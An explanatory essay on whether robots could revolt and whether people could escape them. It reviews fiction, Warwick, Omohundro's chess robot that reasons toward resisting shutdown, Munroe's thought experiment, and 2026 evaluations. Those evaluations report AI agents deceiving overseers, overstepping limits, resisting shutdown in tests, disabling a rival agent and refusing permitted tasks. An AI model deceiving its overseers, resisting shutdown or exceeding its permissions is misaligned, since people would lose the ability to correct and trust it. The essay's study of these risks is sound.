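# Could robots rise up against humanity, and could people simply walk away from them?

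## The argument that people could simply walk away

A robot uprising, imagined in fiction since 1920, is an event in which many robots act together, against their owners' wishes, to harm people or take control from them. Sceptics have long doubted that this could happen, or argued that people could simply walk away if it did, because robots fall over, get stopped by doors, run out of battery and need people to repair them. *How can we stop robots rising up against the human race?*, an undated BBC Science Focus reply to a reader, said that the best robots of the day struggled on uneven ground and that batteries had improved far less than computers in fifty years, so people could probably defeat a robot army by controlling its access to chargers. It added that an uprising would need machines that exceeded humans in power, intelligence, self-awareness, self-sufficiency and malevolence, and that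 existing robots had achieved none of these.

The walk-away argument is that people could escape hostile robots by leaving, shutting a door, switching them off or waiting for them to fail. These are separate claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a robot might be too slow to catch anyone but still able to open every door in the building.

### Uprising and takeover

How much the argument proves depends on whether people mean a robot uprising or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans now make. An uprising requires robots with bodies to act together, but a takeover may require neither bodies nor coordination. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an essay in the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the belief that a takeover requires robots a misconception spread by Hollywood and the media.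 Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did not win power by personal strength, but used words to bring millions of others to fight for them. Software that can produce only words, pictures and sounds might therefore get people to do physical work for it by persuading, paying or blackmailing them. Holden Karnofsky has argued on the blog Cold Takes that a large population of AIs without bodies should worry people for similar reasons.

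Researchers write more often about "loss of control" than about a robot uprising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence by an international group of experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the active form, the systems undermine the people overseeing them. In the passive form, people rely on AI for so many decisions that oversight stops working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both as loss of control. People could not run from the passive form, because it involves no revolt or pursuit. It could still end in disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over the future.

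### A ship, a manual and a sales pitch

The popular image of a robot uprising comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Čapek's robots are artificial people with flesh and skin. An island factory makes them in huge numbers, and the world's governments buy them as soldiers. When the robots revolt, they seize the firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships, and one of the factory's managers estimates that they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one.

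The managers do try to walk away. Domin, who runs the factory, ordered a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, six months before the revolt. The managers planned to put to sea with the only written instructions for making robots and dictate terms within a month, since the robots cannot reproduce. The plan fails because robots have already boarded the ship, and they soon aim its guns at the house. An electrified railing keeps the crowd back for a while. Busman, who does the accounts, then proposes trading the instructions for safe passage, and the others agree. But Domin's wife, Helena, burnt both copies that morning, hoping to shut down the factory. The robots capture the power station and kill everyone in the house except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

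Eighty-five years later, Daniel H. Wilson treated the escape as a joke in *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2005), a mock survival manual with real engineering in it. It covers topics such as deceiving face recognition and "hand-to-pincher combat". According to Carnegie Mellon University, Wilson wrote it while he was a graduate student in robotics there. He told Bruce Gerson (2005), writing for the university, that the way to deal with a robot that can punch you in the face is not to get close to it, and that every robotic sensor has a weakness. Asked for a single tip years later, Wilson recommended attacking the sensors first because they are delicate and, as The World (2014) quoted him, "that'll give you time to run away", which assumes that there is somewhere to go.

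In 2021 Elon Musk presented Tesla's plan for a humanoid robot, a robot with roughly human form, usually with two legs, two arms and hands. He said Tesla was designing it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it", InsideEVs reported. Its planned top speed was 5 miles (8 kilometres) an hour. Grace Kay (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils 'Tesla bot', a humanoid robot*, gave its weight as 56 kilograms and its dead lift as 68 kilograms, so an adult might well overpower it, but a child probably could not. Tesla chose these limits, and Tesla or a competitor could choose different ones.

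### How a modern robot works

Most robots have sensors, such as cameras and gauges in the joints, that measure their surroundings and posture. A control program turns the measurements into commands, which the motors carry out, and the sensors then measure the result. This loop repeats many times a second. A robot that has to move about freely runs on a battery. Robots often also have a network link, through which the maker can send new software or a distant computer can do some of the calculation. People could try to stop a robot by covering its cameras, blocking its legs, waiting for its battery to run out or cutting its network link, though cutting the link helps only if the robot depends on it.

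An autonomous robot chooses its own movements from its sensors, while a person steers a remote-controlled one. A remote-controlled robot therefore cannot choose to revolt, though someone who took over its control link could use it to attack people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes remote-controlled robots from the company iRobot at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan after the 2011 accident. They weighed 18 kilograms each, opened access doors with a long arm and sent back pictures of the dials inside. Operators sometimes had to send two, so that the nearer robot could relay the signal from the farther one.

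The control program has changed more than the other parts. Industrial robots used to repeat fixed routines inside a cage, and engineers could limit the danger because they could map in advance where the arm would go. *AI robots can go rogue* (Fazl Barez, 2026) explains that robots now entering homes and hospitals run on foundation models, the same kind of internet-trained AI that powers chatbots. Told to clean up a spill, such a robot interprets the kitchen in front of it and makes up a plan. Because nobody wrote the plan beforehand, engineers can't map the robot's movements in advance and enclose them in a cage. This also weakens the old reassurance that a robot will never attack because no programmer told it to.

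Switches that stop a robot are still useful. Fox Business, in *How to Survive a Robot Apocalypse*, described a laboratory in San Francisco where laser curtains stopped robots that strayed and a robot could move only while an operator squeezed a button. If the operator panicked or was hit on the head, their hand would open and the robot would stop. This is a good design for preventing accidents, which was the laboratory's aim. It would protect people from a robot in the street only if the designers had included the button and the person holding it was willing to let go.

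Robots have long had little dexterity, which is skill at handling objects with hands or grippers, including judging force by touch. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and grasping, have been hard for machines, while calculation has been easy. According to Scientific American's *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, people underrate the skill in walking through a door because millions of years of evolution have made it feel simple.

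### Seven premises, and one about motive

Taken apart, the walk-away argument comes to this:

1. Robots are too slow to catch a person.
2. Obstacles stop them. Rough ground, stairs and above all a closed door will do.
3. They soon run out of power, and people control the chargers.
4. There are too few of them to threaten more than a small number of people.
5. They would not all turn at once, since different firms build them and different owners run them. The danger to this premise is a shared weakness: a flaw present in every machine that runs the same software, so that one fault or attack can affect them all.
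6. They cannot last without human upkeep. Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has observed that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers.
7. Getting out of the robots' reach is enough to be safe.

Čapek saw the importance of coordination. Before learning that the revolt has reached the island, Domin plans to open a factory in every country and make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, who will hate one another and so never unite. In present-day terms, he wants to remove the shared weakness.

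The premise that robots depend on human upkeep has two versions. The first, which The Conversation published with a reference to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, is that computers crash about as often as they did forty years ago, so a conquered humanity would only need to wait for the next system failure. But a crash ends the danger only if nothing restarts the machine. The second version is that robots would gradually fail without people to replace worn joints and dead batteries, repair power lines and run the factories that make spare parts. This version is much harder to dismiss, but it would not apply to what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and grow in number if no humans were left to help.

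The seven premises are often accompanied by another, that robots have no reason to revolt. If that is true, nobody needs to escape, but if it is false, whether people could escape is still an open question. BBC Science Focus treated malevolence as a requirement. Ord's account relies instead on instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help with almost any other aim, such as staying switched on. Ord argues that a sufficiently capable system trained to collect reward would have an incentive to prevent people from turning it off, because it would collect less reward if they did. It would not need to feel fear or resentment.

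There is some evidence for such behaviour, but it is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and strategic deception and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The main weakness was that the test settings were artificial, so it is unclear how the same systems would behave in ordinary use. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

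### One runner, or everybody

For one person fleeing one robot, the argument may need only one true premise, about pursuit. If the person has a head start of distance *d* and moves at speed *p*, a robot moving at speed *r* never catches up when *p* is at least as great as *r*. If *r* is greater, the robot catches up after a time *d*/(*r* − *p*), unless a door or a flat battery stops it. The speed Tesla plans for its robot, 8 kilometres an hour, is faster than a normal walk of about 5, so a walker 100 metres ahead would have two minutes. A jogger moving at 9 kilometres an hour would get away. The jogger must eventually sleep, and a slow robot with a charger could keep following, but a locked door would stop it.

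Humanity is in a different position because it includes infants and hospital patients, and those who do escape still have to eat. Slow robots and closed doors give people time, but that helps only if the danger ends or people can go on living in their refuge. A shortage of robots or poor coordination among them would protect everyone while it lasted, but both depend on how many robots people build and how they connect them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the robots' need for upkeep and the limits of their reach.

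In the epilogue of *R.U.R.*, the robots have no means of making successors. Eight million have died within the year, and in twenty years none will be left. The premise that robots cannot last without human upkeep is true in the play, but it saves nobody, because the robots have already sent ships and expeditions all over the world and found no human survivors except Alquist. Waiting for the machines to fail works only if people can hide for longer than the machines can run.

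Walking away can fail even if no robot pursues the person. A weapon may reach farther than its target can walk. An AI system that controlled money or electricity, or gave orders that other people obeyed, could harm someone who had never been near a robot.

Sceptics also usually show only that today's robots could not rise up, which leaves open whether later ones could. In BGR's *Experts Agree* (2018), David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, offered reassurance because researchers were only beginning to give robots basic motor skills, and the article added the qualifier "at least for now". The article was responding to a video of a four-legged robot using an arm to open a door and hold it for a second robot. *1955*, an entry in explain xkcd, a reader-written guide to Randall Munroe's web comic, mentions the video and recalls that Munroe had earlier expected an uprising to fail quickly.

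Some experts make the stronger claim that AI systems will never develop the capabilities that loss of control would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records this view, along with the view that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. For robots, the stronger claim would be true only if there were an obstacle that engineering could not remove. Speed, doors and batteries are unlikely to be such obstacles, since cars already outrun people and charging can be automated. Upkeep is a more plausible one, because robots would have to maintain mines, factories and power grids as well as themselves, but no known law of physics prevents machines from maintaining other machines.

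## Kevin Warwick's forecast of machine rule, and whether robots would want to rebel

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and would then almost inevitably rule them. He thought machines could come to resist people without any designer intending it.

In Warwick's account, firms automate because it is profitable, so machines take on more and more of the work. He expected some machines to modify themselves, and he thought that those which drifted towards a "will to survive" would be more likely to resist when people tried to switch them off. Machines that resisted would keep running while the others disappeared, so, as in natural selection, resistance could become common even if the first machines had no such tendency. Armies in an arms race also have a reason to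 give their robots more autonomy, and Warwick thought this would be hard to curb. He believed that power comes from intelligence, which engineers could expand almost without limit in a machine, and that people would end up as "merely an insignificant historical dot".

Selection can also favour obedience. Owners copy the machines that obey and scrap the rest, much as farmers bred docile cattle. Warwick's mechanism works only if machines change faster than people can weed out the resistant ones, or if the resistance stays hidden until it is too late to remove.

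The publisher's description of the 1997 edition gave a bold timetable of robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty. By 2002 no robot could do what a cat does, but the longer deadline runs until 2047. John Durant, reviewing the book in the New Statesman, objected that Warwick treated the chess computer Deep Blue as if it had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. In their review in the journal Human Physiology, Medvedev and Aldasheva wrote that people could use other machines to fight any that rebelled, which is reasonable as long as the other machines do not have the same fault.

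### Possible, but not inevitable

In 2000 Blay Whitby, of the University of Sussex, and Kane Oliver replied to Warwick and to others with similar forecasts, such as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. They were concerned that sensational reports were distorting the public's view of AI, and that people were citing the supposed danger to justify restricting research. They addressed only tyranny, in which robots rule people directly and without consent. They left aside the possibility that people might gradually come to depend on machines for the sake of comfort, or that people and machines might change together until neither could do without the other. They also pointed out that machines could surpass people without ruling them, for example if a culture of advanced machines avoided contact with humans.

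Whitby and Oliver accept that robot tyranny is possible. In "The possibility of robot domination", a section of their 2000 paper, they say that nobody can rule out a sudden technical breakthrough. They also reject an argument by the social scientist Perri 6 (the surname is a numeral) that the idea is incoherent. Perri 6 held that robots would need a vast knowledge of the world, sound judgement and the ability to act together. He argued that judgement requires analogy and lateral thinking as well as analysis, and that purely rational agents find it harder to cooperate than agents who share a culture. Robots could therefore acquire these abilities only by becoming "machine persons" who took a full part in human society, and they would then gain power in ways that people usually regard as legitimate. Whitby and Oliver agree that the knowledge would be hard to acquire, but not that it would be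 impossible. They are also not convinced that purely rational robots would be unable to judge or cooperate well enough.

*The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000) objects mainly to Warwick's step from intelligence to power. It points out that neither the most intelligent nor the most knowledgeable people rule human societies, and that intelligence is the only factor Warwick cites for expecting machine tyranny. It also suggests that academics may find it flattering to equate intelligence with power.

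Human politics may be a poor guide here, because people differ from one another in intelligence far less than Warwick expected machines to differ from people. Humans decide what happens to the forests where chimpanzees live, although chimpanzees are stronger. But humans gained that control through language, tools and large numbers, which took a very long time to develop. This partly supports Whitby and Oliver, since intelligence has to produce something else before it gives anyone power. Toby Ord's examples of dictators who ruled through words suggest one way intelligence might lead to power.

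Whitby and Oliver also think that people would have to make, and enforce, a fairly large number of clearly mistaken decisions before robots could dominate them. In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), they treat the problem as "theoretical crime prevention", in which people try not to create the motive, means and opportunity for a takeover. Their safeguards include failsafe mechanisms, buddy systems, ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, humans as the final arbiters of decisions. Because these safeguards will sometimes fail, Whitby and Oliver also warn against letting intelligent machines spread everywhere, and want close scrutiny of any government order requiring all citizens to use a particular technology. They add, a little mischievously, that having technology implanted, as Warwick did, is a good way to make sure it is always with you.

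### Who does the choosing?

Whitby and Oliver see no reason why people would fail to adopt such safeguards, because they believe that most of those in power have "the right stuff". In their reply, they say little about competition, which was half of Warwick's case. Suppose two firms would both rather wait for better safeguards than race each other. Each can win the market by rushing if the other waits, and loses by waiting if the other rushes, so both have a reason to rush. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two states building weapons can face the same problem without either making a mistake from its own point of view.

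The AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers evidence both that a firm can hold back and survive and that it has a reason to keep pace with less careful rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a long defence of the company by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei says that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. But he also argues that the company can raise the industry's standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

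Anthropic's written commitments have moved in the same direction. Its revised safety policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that the company now separates what it will do alone from what it would like every company to be required to do. He considers this a bad sign, since the second list is supposed to describe what safety requires. A defender could answer that a rule only one company follows may do little except change which company leads.

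On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Most of that period came before the call, so the estimate does not show that the call failed, but it does show how fast Anthropic moved while its leaders were worried about speed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) adds that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

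Competition gives reason to doubt Whitby and Oliver's belief that a takeover is improbable, because leaders' good intentions are not enough if a careful leader can lose to a careless one. Warwick's claim that a takeover is inevitable still does not hold, because governments can impose the same rules on every competitor, and companies sometimes slow down without being forced to.

### The chess robot and the plug

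Whitby and Oliver also accuse Warwick and the others of neglecting motive. They ask why robots would make the great effort needed to gain power over humans, and suspect that people who expect this are projecting human motives onto machines. They grant that malevolent people might program robots to want to dominate, but regard human malevolence as a separate and familiar problem.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a robot could be dangerous without having human motives. Even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous, he writes, "unless it is designed very carefully" (Omohundro, 2008). *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) develops the example by giving the robot a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes based on how many games it wins against good players. The robot chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. If someone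 unplugs it, it wins no more games, so preventing this becomes an instrumental goal. If it calculates that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its utility function does not lower the score for murder.

Omohundro uses the same reasoning to derive other drives. The robot would have a reason to break into computers, because extra computing power would improve its chess, and to rob banks, because money would pay for books and tutors. It would resist being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It might also spread copies of itself to different places, so that losing one would matter less.

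Suppose the robot expects to win *N* games if it keeps running, and people will unplug it with probability *q* if it does nothing, so that doing nothing gives it (1 − *q*)*N* expected wins. Suppose also that an attempt to prevent this succeeds with probability *s*, and that people unplug the robot for good if the attempt fails. Resisting then gives it *sN* expected wins, so it should resist only when *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. A robot that was certain to be unplugged would lose nothing by resisting. One facing a 10 per cent chance of being unplugged would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of success, so a weak robot with Omohundro's motive would behave just like a robot without it.

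The argument has several assumptions:

- The robot consistently maximises expected utility.
- Its utility function includes future games and gives no weight to human life or obedience.
- It has enough information about the world to connect the plug with its future games, and some means of acting on that information.

An ordinary chess program fails the last condition, because it represents a board and contains no information about plugs. Omohundro also describes the drives as tendencies that a system will act on "unless something explicitly contradicts them", and recommends adding cooperative goals, laws, and ways to enforce those laws. These additions would need some care, because a penalty for killing would give the robot a reason to spare the roboticist, but the robot could still lock the door to the room with the plug to avoid being unplugged.

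In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this argument to friends, while members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to object. The conclusion does follow from the assumptions, but it is harder to tell whether real AI systems satisfy them, and in particular whether they pursue any goal consistently enough.

A paper by Anthropic researchers, presented at a machine learning conference in April 2026, suggests that they often do not. The researchers gave models the same problem many times and divided the errors into bias (a consistent lean towards one wrong answer) and variance (scatter). As tasks became harder, the errors became more scattered. The researchers therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*,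 accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion, because the method needs tasks with a known correct answer and so cannot assess behaviour in open-ended situations. Her objection matters for the chess robot too, since preventing its own shutdown is a task with no known correct answer. Still, a machine whose errors are scattered could injure someone but would have trouble sustaining a revolt.

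### Brooks's case against worrying

By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay that Robohub republished, that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour, and hands or other tools that could outdo people's. Machine learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it did not give a machine desires or an understanding of what a cat is.

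Brooks's main example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his former company iRobot, which he called perhaps the most intentional robot in the world. It finds its way around moved furniture, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a patch of floor until its acoustic sensors stop detecting dirt. But it has no information that people exist, and treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from his later company Rethink Robotics, would stop and back off when it hit someone, but it could not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it. Brooks wrote that nobody was seriously trying to give such robots a broad understanding of the world, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. He predicted that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

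Several of these premises have failed well before 2044. Companies now do connect general AI models to robots, as in Fazl Barez's example of the robot told to clean up a spill. The claim that machine learning cannot produce goal-directed behaviour also looks wrong now. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that they could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects was easy to check. To complete them, an agent must keep working towards a result through many steps. Such tests cannot settle whether it has "volition" in Brooks's sense, which is a philosophical question.

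His premise about understanding people is partly right. Current models can discuss human motives at length and mislead users, but METR found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries, all of which an uprising would require. Brooks's doubt about hands is better supported.

Brooks may well still be right about malice, since there is no good evidence that any AI system hates people. But his argument is about what a robot would need to be evil towards humans, and Omohundro's chess robot is not evil in that sense. It harms the roboticist because the roboticist is in the way, and it could do so with much less understanding of people than malice requires. Brooks's Roomba, which does not distinguish a person from a chair leg, has no reason to attack people or to spare them, so it is safe mainly because it is small and weak.

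### What evaluators know about current models

Evidence about the motives of today's AI comes mostly from software agents rather than robots, though some robots now run on similar models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. METR sorted its findings under means, motive and opportunity, the headings Whitby and Oliver used for their imaginary crime. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

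METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. This fits part of Omohundro's argument, since the agents broke rules to pursue an assigned goal. But real-world evidence is missing for the part about long-term drives for survival and resources. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, but those settings were also artificial.

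Real incidents can be hard to interpret as well. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The break-ins were real, but a break-in by a model that has been told it is in a simulation does not show that it would knowingly break into a real system.

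Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Misalignment here means a tendency to act against the developers' intentions. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to a Japanese article on the report (ITmedia, 2026). The reasons included controlled tests in which the model Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about its work and, when several agents were competing for resources, shut down a rival agent. In other tests it refused permitted tasks on ethical grounds, which may seem reassuring but also means that it did not simply follow instructions.

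For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They questioned its methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

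Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. This part of its case concerns ability, which is less reassuring when limited than good motives would be. As in the chess robot example, a system that would probably fail if it resisted has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so good behaviour from today's models is limited evidence about stronger ones. Testing does not easily solve this problem. Anthropic acknowledges in its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply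 taught the models to do well on the tests.

AI systems are also becoming more capable. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

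## Randall Munroe's test: every existing machine turns on us

A machine can attack people only with the body it has, whatever its motives. In 2012 a reader asked the xkcd cartoonist Randall Munroe, who once worked on robots at NASA, how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe assumed that technology would not advance and that every existing machine would start attacking people blindly. He did not ask why the machines would do this or who had reprogrammed them.

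Under the second rule, all the robots turn at once, which sceptics assume would not happen. This gives the machines a large advantage. Munroe, who wrote that "robots never, ever work right," still expected the revolt to end quickly, with the robots broken down or stuck against walls.

### Munroe's inventory

Munroe began with laboratory robots, which he imagined leaping off their benches, charging at the door and falling over. The few that could turn a doorknob or found the door open would then have to cross the rubber threshold. Hours later, people would find most of the escaped robots in nearby bathrooms, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a human. In the joke, the uprising fails both because the robots move badly and because they cannot recognise their targets.

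Phones are everywhere but have almost no way to hurt anyone. They could run up credit card bills, make piercing noises, or vibrate off tables onto people's toes.

Munroe took cars more seriously. Most are parked at any given moment, and in 2012 few could sense where they were going without a driver. A parked car that got into gear would accelerate blindly and would be more likely to hit a tree or a telephone pole than a person.

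To estimate how many cars were moving, he divided the distance Americans drive in a year by the average speed of a moving car:

3 trillion miles a year ÷ 30 miles an hour = 100 billion hours of driving a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so an average of about 11.4 million cars are moving on US roads at any moment, which Munroe rounded to ten million. Their drivers and a few million passengers would be in real danger. The cars could control the throttle, disable the power steering and set off the airbags. But drivers could still pull the parking brake, and they could steer because a mechanical linkage connected the steering wheel to the road wheels. Munroe expected the cars to take "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one".

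The biggest robots are in factories, bolted to the floor, and are dangerous only to people within reach of the arm. Battlebots, which hobbyists build to fight in contests, cannot reach a person sitting on the kitchen counter, and an overflowing sink would destroy them. Bomb-disposal and riot-control robots would be more menacing, but armies and police forces had a limited number and probably kept most of them in boxes or storage lockers. Munroe thought a couple of firefighters could subdue any prototype armed with a machine gun within seconds.

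Munroe considered military drones the closest thing to the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, and said they would be pretty dangerous. But only some would be in the air when the revolt began, and those would soon run out of fuel and missiles. Many of the rest would be stuck in their hangars, bumping against the doors.

### Nuclear weapons

Munroe made an exception for nuclear weapons. In theory a launch requires people and no computer system issues the orders, but computers pass on messages and display information at every level of the decision. Under his rules all of them would turn on us, so they could deceive the people who turn the keys. Some might ignore a false order, but Munroe was certain that others would obey it.

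This attack does not need a robot that can walk, see or open a door, because people do the physical work, as they did for the dictators Ord describes. People could not escape it by shutting a door.

Munroe then found some hope in the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can destroy delicate electronics. The pulse usually has a fairly short range, but people and computers tend to be in the same places, so the machines could not bomb people without also hitting themselves. An explosion in the upper atmosphere would have a much stronger effect. Munroe thought a few lucky strikes by people, or mistakes by the machines, could wipe the machines out almost completely. He ended by asking whether the machines had ever played tic-tac-toe, an allusion to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer learns from the game that nobody can win a nuclear war.

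The hope depends on changing the rules, as Munroe acknowledged. Up to this point his machines' only goal is to destroy people, so they would not hold back to protect their own circuits. The pulse would deter only machines that were trying to take over and therefore needed to survive. People would also have trouble launching their own weapons if the computers involved had joined the other side, and the pulse would damage the electronics that supply people with power and water.

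When Munroe's piece appeared, Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* presented it as reassurance. That reading is fair for the doors and the paper towel dispenser, but Munroe also allowed for a nuclear attack that "doomed our civilization", even if the machines perished too.

### The same inventory in 2026

Munroe dismissed some machines because they could not move, others because they could not see, and others because they were scarce or would run out of fuel. Engineers can remove some of these limits but not others, so each class of machine needs to be reassessed.

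**Humanoid robots.** Companies now sell walking robots, which in 2012 were mostly found in laboratories. Estimates for 2025 vary widely. The lowest is about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres), from *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. That figure excludes consumer and military humanoids but includes machines without legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000, Fortune (2026) reported. The highest estimate is 16,000 installations, from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

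Estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. The head of a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 for China alone, which Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reported as 97 per cent of the world total.

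Manufacturers also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which specialises in robots with legs, objects when its rival Agibot counts robots that have a human-like torso on wheels. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) also reports that Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots. The distinction matters because people would probably find it easier to escape a wheeled robot by climbing stairs.

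The most recent count is from Counterpoint. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide from July to September, and more than 38,000 since January. Adding Counterpoint's figure for 2025 brings the total to about 54,000, or one humanoid for every 150,000 people. If the Chinese industry body's higher figure is right, the total is above 70,000.

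Most of these machines are not doing physical work alongside people. According to Counterpoint Research, shows, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, while factories took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, though that might include robots rented out to dance at trade fairs. IFR notes that most uses are still specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. A robot that depends on an operator would be poor at attacking people without one.

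Some robots can now open doors, so Munroe's comic scenario of robots crashing into them is less reliable than it was. The small number of humanoid robots is better protection, at least for now.

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number of factory robots in use in 2025 at 5 million, up 9 per cent in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. That is about 600 for every million people, but few can go anywhere. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes most of the robots in Chinese factories as fixed machines built for a single purpose. China installed 59 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, so that description covers much of the world total. Munroe's reason for dismissing factory robots as a threat therefore still holds.

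**Household and service robots.** Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, mostly for use around the home. Businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics, such as moving goods around a warehouse. These figures cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so the real numbers are probably higher. A person could escape a robot vacuum cleaner, like Munroe's battlebots, by sitting on a counter. A loaded warehouse robot could injure someone in an aisle, but it generally needs a flat floor.

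**Ordinary cars** have changed more than Munroe's other machines. According to Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, a Greek report that cites the International Energy Agency, about half of the new cars in 2025 could accelerate, brake and steer while a driver supervised. Manufacturers sell roughly 80 million cars a year, so that is about 40 million from one year's sales alone.

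Such a car's sensors detect the road and other vehicles, which removes much of the blindness that made Munroe's parked cars harmless. Moving cars are also more dangerous. In 2012 Munroe imagined a car disabling its power steering, but a car with a software-controlled steering motor can turn the wheel itself. Most such cars still have a mechanical linkage, so the driver could pull against the motor.

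Even so, engineers designed these systems to assist a driver, and they might do badly in an empty car hunting for pedestrians. The number of capable cars also doesn't show how many could receive hostile software at the same time.

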